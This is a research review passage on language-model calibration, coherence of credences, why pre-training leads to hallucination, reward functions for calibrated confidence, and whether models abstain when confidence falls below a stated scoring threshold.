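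The results are promising but preliminary. They come from one author, have not been peer reviewed, and rely on questions that followed fixed templates. Training also reduced incoherence in Phi-3.5, a model from another family, and its effect carried over to negations worded in a new way. One of four runs with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with only 51% of facts correct, though other settings avoided this in a small follow-up. Nobody has shown that the method works for a frontier model or for ordinary conversation.

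A low guaranteed profit can also be misleading, because a model can be coherent simply by being certain of a consistent set of answers, true or not. Before any of this training, the 7-billion-parameter model had a median profit of only 0.0001 on questions in a single format, but Dragonevskiy later found that nearly all of its credences were close to 0 or 1.

A correction that improves the Brier score can still reduce the number of right answers. Suppose a model gives a true claim a probability of 0.6 under one wording and 0.3 under another. Averaging them to 0.45 makes the model coherent and lowers its total Brier score from 0.65 to 0.605. But if a claim needs a probability above 0.5 to be accepted, the model now rejects the claim under both wordings instead of just one. When Dragonevskiy corrected an untrained model's probabilities in this way, its accuracy rose from 53% to 61% on negations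 but fell from 50% to 47% on questions with two wordings.

The strong correlation between coherence and accuracy across 15 models therefore does not mean that training for one will produce the other. Andrews cites some evidence that accuracy training helps coherence. In a 2025 experiment by Chandak and co-authors, training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts also made the forecasts more coherent, although the training did not reward coherence directly.

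## How well does a language model's confidence match its accuracy?

Training a model to be coherent does not ensure that its confidence matches how often it is right. Confidence can mean the probability the model assigns to the next token, the probability it assigns to a whole answer, or a percentage it states in words. A model can be calibrated by one of these measures and badly miscalibrated by another.

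### Tokens, answers and percentages

A model's next-token probabilities are calibrated if, for example, the tokens it gives a probability of 0.3 come next in real text 30% of the time. This kind of calibration has little to do with truth. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that trigram models, an old type that predicts each word from the two before it, are naturally calibrated in this sense but mostly generate gibberish.

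The probability a model assigns to an answer is closer to a credence, but it is less informative when the model reasons at length first. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the probability of the final answer was then far too high, because the model had usually settled on that answer while reasoning.

A language model generates its stated confidence as text, and the percentage it gives need not match its other probabilities. Matta and colleagues compared three kinds of confidence for the same Qwen model on short factual questions. The root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.778 for stated percentages, 0.700 for P(True) and 0.251 for agreement between repeated answers.

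### Why pre-training leads to false statements

A model that predicts text well can still generate falsehoods, even if its training text contains none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by relating the task of generating statements to the simpler task of telling valid statements from erroneous ones.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of erroneous ones. Half of the test items in the simpler task come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are random members of E. Any language model can do this task. It classifies a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of erroneous statements. The theorem is

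generation error ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cutoff and their total probability in the source of the training text.

Suppose a model has to complete a sentence about the birthday of a person whose birthday it has never seen. If it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, it generates a wrong date with probability 364/365, or about 0.9973. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364, and every date's probability is below it. The model therefore classifies every date as wrong and misclassifies the half of the test items that show the correct date. With a misclassification rate of 0.5 and δ equal to 0, the theorem gives a minimum error of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, also about 0.9973.

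The proof considers the statements above and below the cutoff separately:

- Each erroneous statement above the cutoff makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test items, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. These statements therefore add at least twice as much to the generation error as to the misclassification rate.
- Below the cutoff, the classifier's mistakes are valid statements that it rejects. They make up twice as large a share of the training source as of the test items. The model must give the statements below the cutoff at least that share of its probability, minus δ. At most |V|/|E| of this can go to valid statements, because there are only |V| of them and none has a probability above 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors.

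Pre-training tends to make δ small. If the model gave too little total probability to the statements above the cutoff, raising all their probabilities by the same factor and lowering the others would improve its fit to the training text. Training should already have made such an easy improvement by the time it ends.

The theorem has a corollary about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from a general pattern. It uses an idea of Alan Turing's, that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the training examples about birthdays concern a person whose birthday appears only once, then roughly 20% of further examples will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. Let s be this share, N the number of training examples and |E| the number of wrong answers to each question. With a probability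 of at least 99%,

generation error ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For 100 million examples, s = 0.2 and 364 wrong dates, the minimum error is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 0.18 − δ. This minimum could not be much higher, since Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error in this example would be at most about 0.201.

The corollary explains why models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since the training text repeats them many times. But the training text also tends to repeat references to books and articles, so the corollary does not explain why models invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may represent such facts poorly, much as a model that processes text as tokens has difficulty counting letters.

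### Why calibrated predictors can assert falsehoods

Predicting text and asserting facts are different tasks. In an example from Kalai and Vempala, a phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", because people often write about tuna sandwiches. But if a model made up a sentence saying who ate a tuna sandwich, where and when, that sentence would almost certainly be false.

The model that gives 1/365 to each date has a reasonable credence in all of them. It goes wrong if it picks a date at random and states it as fact, because it then accepts a claim in which its credence is only about 0.003. It could instead say that it does not know, or name a date and say that it has about a 0.3% chance of being right. If it gave dates with that estimate for thousands of people, its stated confidence would be calibrated. The theorem allows this because it constrains how often the model generates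 false statements, not how accurately it can report its confidence in them.

A model that always says it does not know makes no false statements. If half of the training text about birthdays gives a date, this model has a δ of 0.5, so it is a badly calibrated predictor of text. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a well-trained assistant to be poorly calibrated in this sense, though its credences can still be perfectly calibrated.

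Giving up calibration does not itself prevent false statements, since a model that always gives the same wrong date is also miscalibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a more general result in Kalai and Vempala's framework. If a model gives some probability to statements outside its training data, then with high probability it gives some to false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone does not solve the problem. However, the framework assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for sums, because a model can work those out.

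### Measurements of recent models

The worst recent calibration result comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They excluded 13 that were already solved or badly formulated. The model's average probability for the other 87 was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found 9.

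The selection of conjectures does not explain this miscalibration, because forecasts that are calibrated at every level stay calibrated when those below 0.5 are discarded. A more serious limitation is that the attempts had no fixed budget, so the results do not show the chance of success for a given amount of work.

The probabilities were still useful for ranking the conjectures. A randomly chosen solved conjecture had a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. This measure, called the AUROC, would be 50% if the probabilities were uninformative. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of at least 0.75 and only 5 of the other 70. But its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the score of about 0.093 it would have received by always forecasting 0.103, the actual success rate.

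GPT-5.6 Sol was also overconfident in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested AI agents on question answering. Nearly all its stated confidences were between 90 and 100. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale and was close to calibrated on the clean version of the task, but slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

Errors were smaller on multiple-choice questions. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private questions with four options each. Some required calculation or spatial reasoning, while others asked for a particular word in a well-known book or for details a model could hardly know, such as the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model chose an option and stated the probability that its choice was right. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs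 Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured models' confidence when they filled gaps in proofs.

The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For the agents, it instead gives the gap for answers with a stated confidence of at least 90.

| Task | Model | Elicitation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open conjectures | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Stated chance of solving, before trying | 0.513 |
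| Agent question answering, clean | GPT-5.6 Sol | Stated confidence, 0–100 | 0.156 |
| Agent question answering, buried evidence | GPT-5.6 Sol | Stated confidence, 0–100 | 0.170 |
| Multiple choice | GPT-5 Standard | Stated probability, 0–100 | 0.067 |
| Multiple choice | Claude Opus 4.6 | Stated probability, 0–100 | 0.069 |
| Multiple choice | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Stated probability, 0–100 | 0.086 |
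| Multiple choice | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Stated probability, 0–100 | 0.344 |
| Gaps in proofs | GPT-5.2 | Confidence level | 0.12 |
| Gaps in proofs | Gemini 3.1 | Confidence level | 0.12 |
| Gaps in proofs | Claude Opus 4.5 | Confidence level | 0.13 |

The models in the last seven rows are older than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the table doesn't show that calibration has improved over time. The tasks also differ too much for a fair ranking of models. Calibration is easier for a choice among four options, where a model with no relevant knowledge can assign 25% to each, than for a proof that nobody has found.

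ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated model because it had the lowest Brier score, 0.103. But the Brier score also rewards resolution, and GPT-5 Standard had a slightly lower ECE. Five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25%. The strongest models were underconfident about the details they could hardly know. They often stated 25%, although they guessed right more often than that. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105 and an ECE of 0.053, lower than any model's.

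In the proof study, GPT-5.2 had an error of 0.008 at the highest confidence level, compared with 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. A user could therefore rely on GPT-5.2's highest confidence level much more than its overall error of 0.12 suggests.

Some benchmarks penalize wrong answers without recording the model's confidence. The index in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. On an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43. These scores reflect both knowledge and a tendency to abstain, so they do not measure calibration directly. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly. If its index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong,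 it answers about 22% incorrectly and abstains on only about 10%.

### What post-training does to calibration

Chuan Guo and co-authors documented overconfidence in neural networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed that large language models could do better, reporting well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions. A year later, OpenAI published calibration curves for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice test, before and after reinforcement learning. The model was clearly less well calibrated afterwards, although this training had reduced how often it made things up.

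Developers now also use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, often with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a correct answer the model is sure of. The reward doesn't depend on stated confidence either, so this training does not correct a model that always claims to be certain.

Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. Its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and its ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. But a model with this accuracy that gave every answer 100% confidence would also have an ECE of 0.37. The AUROC was 0.50, so the model's confidence did not help separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration on HotpotQA improved only because more answers were right. On six other question sets, where accuracy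 hardly changed, the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

Post-training does not always harm calibration, and much seems to depend on what it rewards. Matta and colleagues found that human feedback and step-by-step reasoning improved their measures of usefulness, which cover calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, but neither made the credences coherent. The effect of longer reasoning is unclear. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's ECE was 0.078 with low reasoning effort, 0.067 with standard effort and 0.076 with high effort, and these differences are within the variation between runs.

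### A reward for calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues tried a reward that depends on stated confidence as well as correctness. The model gives an answer and then states a confidence q. If v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = v − (q − v)²

This is the usual reward for correctness minus the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

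p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

For a given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence q equal to p, the probability that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 0.6 chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.36, while one with a 0.3 chance has an expected reward of 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets no reward.

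Without the correctness term, the model would do best by giving answers it knew to be wrong. If the reward were only the negative Brier score, an honest answer with a 0.6 chance of being right would earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0. Adding a reward of 1 for correctness doesn't always remove this incentive. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, the honest answer would still earn about −0.07 on average, less than the deliberately wrong one.

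Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, with some of the relevant paragraphs removed to vary the amount of evidence. The table also includes an alternative that needs more compute, in which a second model is trained to predict whether the first model's answers are correct.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
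| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA and hardly affected accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from having the model analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence. That analysis lowered the ECE of the model trained only for correctness from 0.37 to only 0.34, while the model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without it.

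### Choosing among reward functions

Reinforcement learning for calibration can use rewards other than the Brier score. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers rewards that give f(c) for a correct answer with stated confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one, where f and g can be any functions. It works out when such a reward encourages both honest confidence and correct answers.

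Suppose a model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true probability c of being correct. If f(c) is the reward for a correct answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one, the expected reward is c · f(c) + (1 − c) · g(c), and its derivative is f(c) − g(c). A better chance of being right therefore never lowers the expected reward as long as a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one with the same stated confidence. If f rises with confidence and g falls, this only needs to be checked for confidences close to 0. Damani's reward meets the condition because f and g both approach 0 there. If the Brier penalty were twice as large, f would approach −1 while g still approached 0, and a model with less than a 0.5 chance of being right would do better by answering wrongly on purpose.

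Tan and colleagues also relate these rewards to acceptance thresholds. In a quiz that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for an error, the best confidence threshold for answering is t. If t is drawn at random with probability density 2(1 − t), which favors low thresholds, and the model answers only when its stated confidence is above t, its average score is exactly Damani's reward. Training a model with this reward therefore amounts to training it for many acceptance thresholds at once.

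In experiments with small models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, the badly designed rewards had the predicted effect. Training Qwen2.5-3B with the Brier or logarithmic score alone reduced its accuracy to almost zero. When the reward combined correctness with a doubled Brier penalty, the model gave up mainly on difficult questions. On a version of HotpotQA, its accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% after training for correctness alone. Some of the models' replies were "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

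Some of the rewards that do not encourage wrong answers penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. Suppose an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right. With Damani's reward, stating a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.5 lowers the model's average reward by 0.04 compared with stating 0.7. The reward that Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid has f(c) = c for right answers and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c) for wrong ones. It lowers the average by about 0.13 for stating 0.9 but only about 0.05 for stating 0.5. Models trained with such rewards tended to be less overconfident, which is useful when accepting a false answer is harmful.

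A sound incentive can still produce poor results. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the hybrid reward reduced accuracy on the easiest third from 53% to 33%, although in theory the reward gives a model no incentive to answer wrongly. The theory identifies the best policy but does not show that training will produce it.

### New subjects and longer tasks

The gains from calibration training only partly carry over to new subjects. Damani's model trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.21 on the other six datasets, which included mathematics, science and general knowledge. This is less than half the error of the model trained only for correctness, but seven times its own error on HotpotQA. If a model's confidence were 0.21 too high throughout, answers that just passed an acceptance threshold of 0.75 would be right only 54% of the time. The confidences that Damani's model assigned to incompatible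 answers to the same question also often summed to more than 1.

Training on mathematics gave similar results. Compared with training for correctness alone, the combined reward lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects. A version that first learned from 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty reached an ECE of 0.18 on other subjects, but its accuracy there was 43.8%, compared with 47.8% for the untrained model.

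Researchers do not know whether the gains carry over to multi-step agent tasks. Damani et al. and Tan et al. trained and tested their models on questions with a single answer that a program could check. Their models stated their confidence after working out the answer, but someone deciding whether to give an agent a long task needs to know its chance of success beforehand, as in the study of open conjectures. Long tasks also provide fewer outcomes to learn from, because an agent may work for hours before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded.

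## Do language models abstain when their confidence is below the threshold?

Training a model to state accurate confidence does not ensure that it uses that confidence to decide whether to answer. A model could correctly put its chance of being right at 60% and still answer when the penalty for a wrong answer is ten times the reward for a right one, even though the threshold formula then gives about 91%. One reason to expect this behavior is that most benchmarks that developers use to compare models reward answering every question.

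### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

A typical benchmark gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", so the acceptance threshold is 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, abstaining is never the best reply, whatever the model believes about the question, because at least one answer must have some chance of being correct.

Under this kind of grading, the less reliable of two models can score higher. The table shows how two OpenAI models did on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with no information about scoring in the prompt. The last column is the average score if 1 point had been deducted for each error.

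| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 |

o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, but it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Its higher accuracy did not reflect greater knowledge, because when Kalai and colleagues told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

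A separate test for false statements may do little to discourage guessing if the main benchmarks still reward it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer containing factual errors could earn 5 or 6. Developers use scores like these to choose training data and methods, so the incentive to guess can shape a model during development.

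### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to the questions of existing benchmarks. For a threshold t, the prompt gives the scoring as 1 point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. This creates the same incentive as giving 0 for abstaining and deducting t/(1 − t) for an error, so a threshold of 0.75 corresponds to a penalty of 3 points. Since the model no longer has to guess the penalty, it can follow the rule by guessing freely when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when unsure if the penalty is high, and this caution no longer lowers its score.

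In February 2026, they tested four frontier models on all SimpleQA questions with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The table gives average scores on the penalty scale, where a model that always abstains scores 0. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reproduces the scores in the last two columns.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty 1, rule not stated | Penalty 1, rule stated | Penalty 3, rule stated | Penalty 9, rule stated |
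|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Stating the rule helped all four models at a penalty of 1, and they all abstained more as the threshold rose. But they did not abstain enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, each would have scored higher by never answering.

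The scores also limit how accurate the answers can have been. With a penalty of 9, the average score is

coverage × (10 × accuracy − 9)

where accuracy is the share of the given answers that are right. For Gemini 3 Pro this equals −1.50. If the model answered every question, its accuracy was 75%, and if it answered fewer, its accuracy was lower still. The same calculation gives upper limits of 77% to 80% for the other three. A calibrated model that followed the rule would have been right more than 90% of the time when it answered.

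Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as overconfidence. But a model with accurate credences would also score badly if it gave too little weight to the threshold when deciding whether to answer, and we can't distinguish the two causes from the scores alone.

The experiment mainly tested whether stating the rule would encourage developers to reduce false answers. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Without a stated rule, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models (from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro), so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With a stated rule, the same procedure improved every model's score at every penalty above 0. With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which also helped.

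Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the practical objection that users rarely state a threshold. Someone who asks whether a mushroom is edible expects the assistant to know that a mistake could be fatal. A model could follow stated thresholds perfectly and still misjudge the stakes when the user doesn't mention them.

### What following a threshold requires

If a model abstains more after reading a scoring rule, it may be responding to the threshold or only to the suggestion that it could abstain. Moon, an independent researcher, therefore separates three requirements for following the rule: the model must treat abstention as an available reply, apply the threshold to the probability that its answer is correct, and have a usable estimate of that probability and act on it.

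Moon tested these requirements on 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The checkpoints came from three stages in the training of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The questions came from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and PopQA, which asks about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. For 500 of the questions, Moon varied the threshold and whether the prompt included an extra line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average abstention rate.

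| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should raise it. The models abstained 10% of the time when told to answer only if they were more than 75% sure and otherwise to abstain, compared with 55% when asked to say "I don't know" if they did not know, with no threshold given.

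Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. But four other open models abstained on 38% to 66% of the questions with the extra line, and their abstention rates changed almost as little, by at most 3.4 points.

A flat abstention rate can also be the right response, because a model with a credence below 0.5 in nearly all its answers should abstain at every threshold in the table. With the extra line, the final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions, and when it had to answer those questions, it was right only 32% of the time. That much doubt would still be excessive for the 12 checkpoints as a group. By recalibrating their P(True) scores, which measure the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, Moon could select a subset containing 46% of the questions, on which 71% of their answers were right.

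Individual decisions provide a stricter test. A model with a fixed credence of 0.8 in an answer should give it at a threshold of 0.75 and withhold it at 0.9. It should never withhold an answer at one threshold and give it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the models broke this pattern on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and the final version of OLMo 3 broke it on 40%. These decisions are consistent with the rule only if stating a different threshold changed the model's credence. Moon cannot rule this out, but it would be a different fault, because the threshold is not evidence about the answer.

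### When the model is told the probability

A model might fail to follow the rule only because it can't estimate how likely it is to be right. To test this, Moon showed the model its earlier answer to each of 50 questions, stated the probability that the answer was correct, gave the scoring rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9.

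At probabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%, the right decision changes from answering to abstaining when the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9. At 20%, 40% and 95%, it stays the same. Moon measured how much the higher threshold reduced the probability of giving the answer in the first group, then subtracted the reduction in the second. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where a model that ignores the threshold scores 0 and one that follows the rule exactly scores 1.

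This measure gives a low score to a model that shifts gradually between answering and abstaining, even if the shift happens around the right probabilities. Such a model would score 0.22 if the shift were fairly gradual and 0.05 if it were more gradual. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, so their low scores may partly reflect disagreement with that probability. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the stated probability, yet its final version scored only 0.093. When the prompt described an unspecified quiz question instead of a real one, the average score for all 12 checkpoints rose to 0.182.

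Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 (also 14 billion parameters), did better, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, although Moon gave them only 20 questions. But when they had to decide whether to answer a question or abstain, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. They could apply a threshold to a probability in the prompt without applying one to their own uncertainty.

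These findings come from a single author, and the evidence for the research plan is largely that author's own word. An external timestamp shows that the plan existed before the grading, but by then the models had already produced their replies, including those with a supplied probability. Another language model did most of the grading. Using a simpler grader that looked for set phrases changed some results about stated confidence, but not the finding that the models barely responded to the threshold.

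### Do decisions follow stated confidence?

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, for a decision to answer or abstain and a stated confidence. A correct answer earned 1 point and abstaining earned 0. The penalty for an error ranged from 0.1 to 100, which moved the confidence threshold for answering from 0.09 to 0.99. How often the models abstained and how confident they said they were hardly changed with the penalty.

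The mismatch was clearest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 0.51 when the penalty was at least 10, although it would need a confidence of at least 0.91 to justify answering at such penalties. Only 19% of its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

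Wang and colleagues conclude that models often know how uncertain they are but fail to act on it. The evidence that models fail to act is stronger than the evidence that they know. On Humanity's Last Exam, all ten models had an expected calibration error above 0.47, so their stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. A model's real credence may also differ from the percentage it states, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The medical experiment by Yamin and co-authors makes this a serious possibility, because models' decisions revealed information that their stated probabilities had left out.

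Moon also found only a weak link between stated confidence and the decision to answer. Small models were 6 percentage points more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. Several stated at least 90% confidence for nearly every answer, so there was little variation in confidence for their decisions to reflect.

### Rewarding abstention

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that offers 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, which gives a threshold of 0.7. The prompt also asks the model to state its confidence and lists principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. If the model abstains, a second prompt makes it guess, to test whether the answers it withheld were mostly wrong.

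To see which payoff mattered most, Zong and colleagues multiplied each one by 100 in turn and tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA. Under the formula, a reward of 100 for a correct answer lowers the threshold to 0.014, and a penalty of 100 for an error raises it to 0.994. With a reward of 40 for abstaining, the model should never answer, since even a correct answer earns only 1. A model that maximized its expected score would react strongly to all three changes, but GPT-5 mini reacted far more to the reward for abstaining than to the other two. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged, and it made almost no difference to GPT-5 mini's behavior.

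The full prompt made GPT-5 mini fairly selective. It withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and only 19% of those it would have got right. But it still answered too often for the stated payoffs. About 64.5% of the answers it gave were right, so they earned an average of 0.645 − 0.355 = 0.29 points each, less than the 0.4 it could have earned by abstaining. Answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 0.36 points, and those from Llama 3 8B averaged −0.03.

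### Why frontier and small models may differ

At demanding thresholds, always abstaining scored higher than all four frontier models, all 12 small checkpoints and all ten models that took Humanity's Last Exam. The studies also suggest that mentioning or rewarding abstention changes behavior more than raising the stakes does. In a comparison condition, Zong and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and it declined 99.8% of the PopQA questions.

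Results differ on whether models respond to the threshold. The four frontier models abstained more as it rose, while the small checkpoints and the models tested by Wang and colleagues barely changed how often they abstained. In a study by Dharshan Kumaran and co-authors, cited by Moon, large models abstained more at higher thresholds but did not follow them closely. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions even at a threshold of 10%.

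Differences in wording could explain part of this, because Kalai and colleagues offered a reward for abstaining, while Wang and colleagues penalized errors. However, Kalai and colleagues got similar scores in a small check with penalties, and Moon's checkpoints did not respond to the threshold even with the wording that had affected the frontier models.

The frontier models also knew more than the small ones. They were right on 37% to 71% of SimpleQA questions when the prompt stated no rule, compared with 6% to 11% for the four final small models on 200 questions from a verified version of the test. A model that knows almost none of the answers should treat thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 alike by abstaining at both. Three of the four small models instead answered at least 76% of these questions at both thresholds, which their lack of knowledge does not explain.

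Model size may matter more. In three model families, the larger model responded more when the prompt supplied the probability, and the score for OLMo 2 rose from 0.006 at 7 billion parameters to 0.25 at 32 billion. The larger version was also better at choosing which questions to answer, scoring 0.33 at a threshold of 0.75, well above constant abstention. But it was no more responsive to the threshold, abstaining on 40% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 and 37% at 0.9.

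Frontier models also reason at length before answering, so they can compare their confidence with the threshold. A version of OLMo 3 trained to reason abstained on 35% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and 38% at 0.9. The test had only 100 questions, and many replies were cut off by the length limit, so it does not settle whether reasoning helps. These groups of models differ in size, knowledge, reasoning and training all at once, so it is not possible to tell from these studies which factor explains the difference in abstention.

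### Training a model to follow the threshold

One remedy is to train the model to apply the threshold. Moon estimated how likely OLMo 3 was to answer each of 2,276 trivia questions correctly, then trained it to answer when this estimate was above the stated threshold and otherwise to say "I don't know". Moon trained one version on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and a second on thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table compares the share of 1,000 new questions that each version answered with the share that a program would answer by applying the threshold to the same kind of estimate.

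| Threshold | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on four thresholds | Threshold applied by a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0.1% | 1% |

The version trained on two thresholds answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, although it should have answered more. It may have had too little to generalize from, since only 3.3% of the training questions called for an answer at a threshold of 0.9. The version trained on four thresholds steadily reduced its coverage as the threshold rose and beat constant abstention at 0.4 and 0.6, which it had not seen in training, but not at 0.75. It also failed a test that Moon had set in advance, which required its decisions at each unseen threshold to match the program's decisions at that threshold better than the program's decisions at the neighboring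 trained thresholds. The improvement comes from one training run, which also used 50% more examples, so the extra thresholds may not be the only reason for it.

When the prompt also said "Keep your reply to a few words", both versions answered about 93% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75. Many users ask for short replies, so a safeguard that fails under that instruction is of little use.

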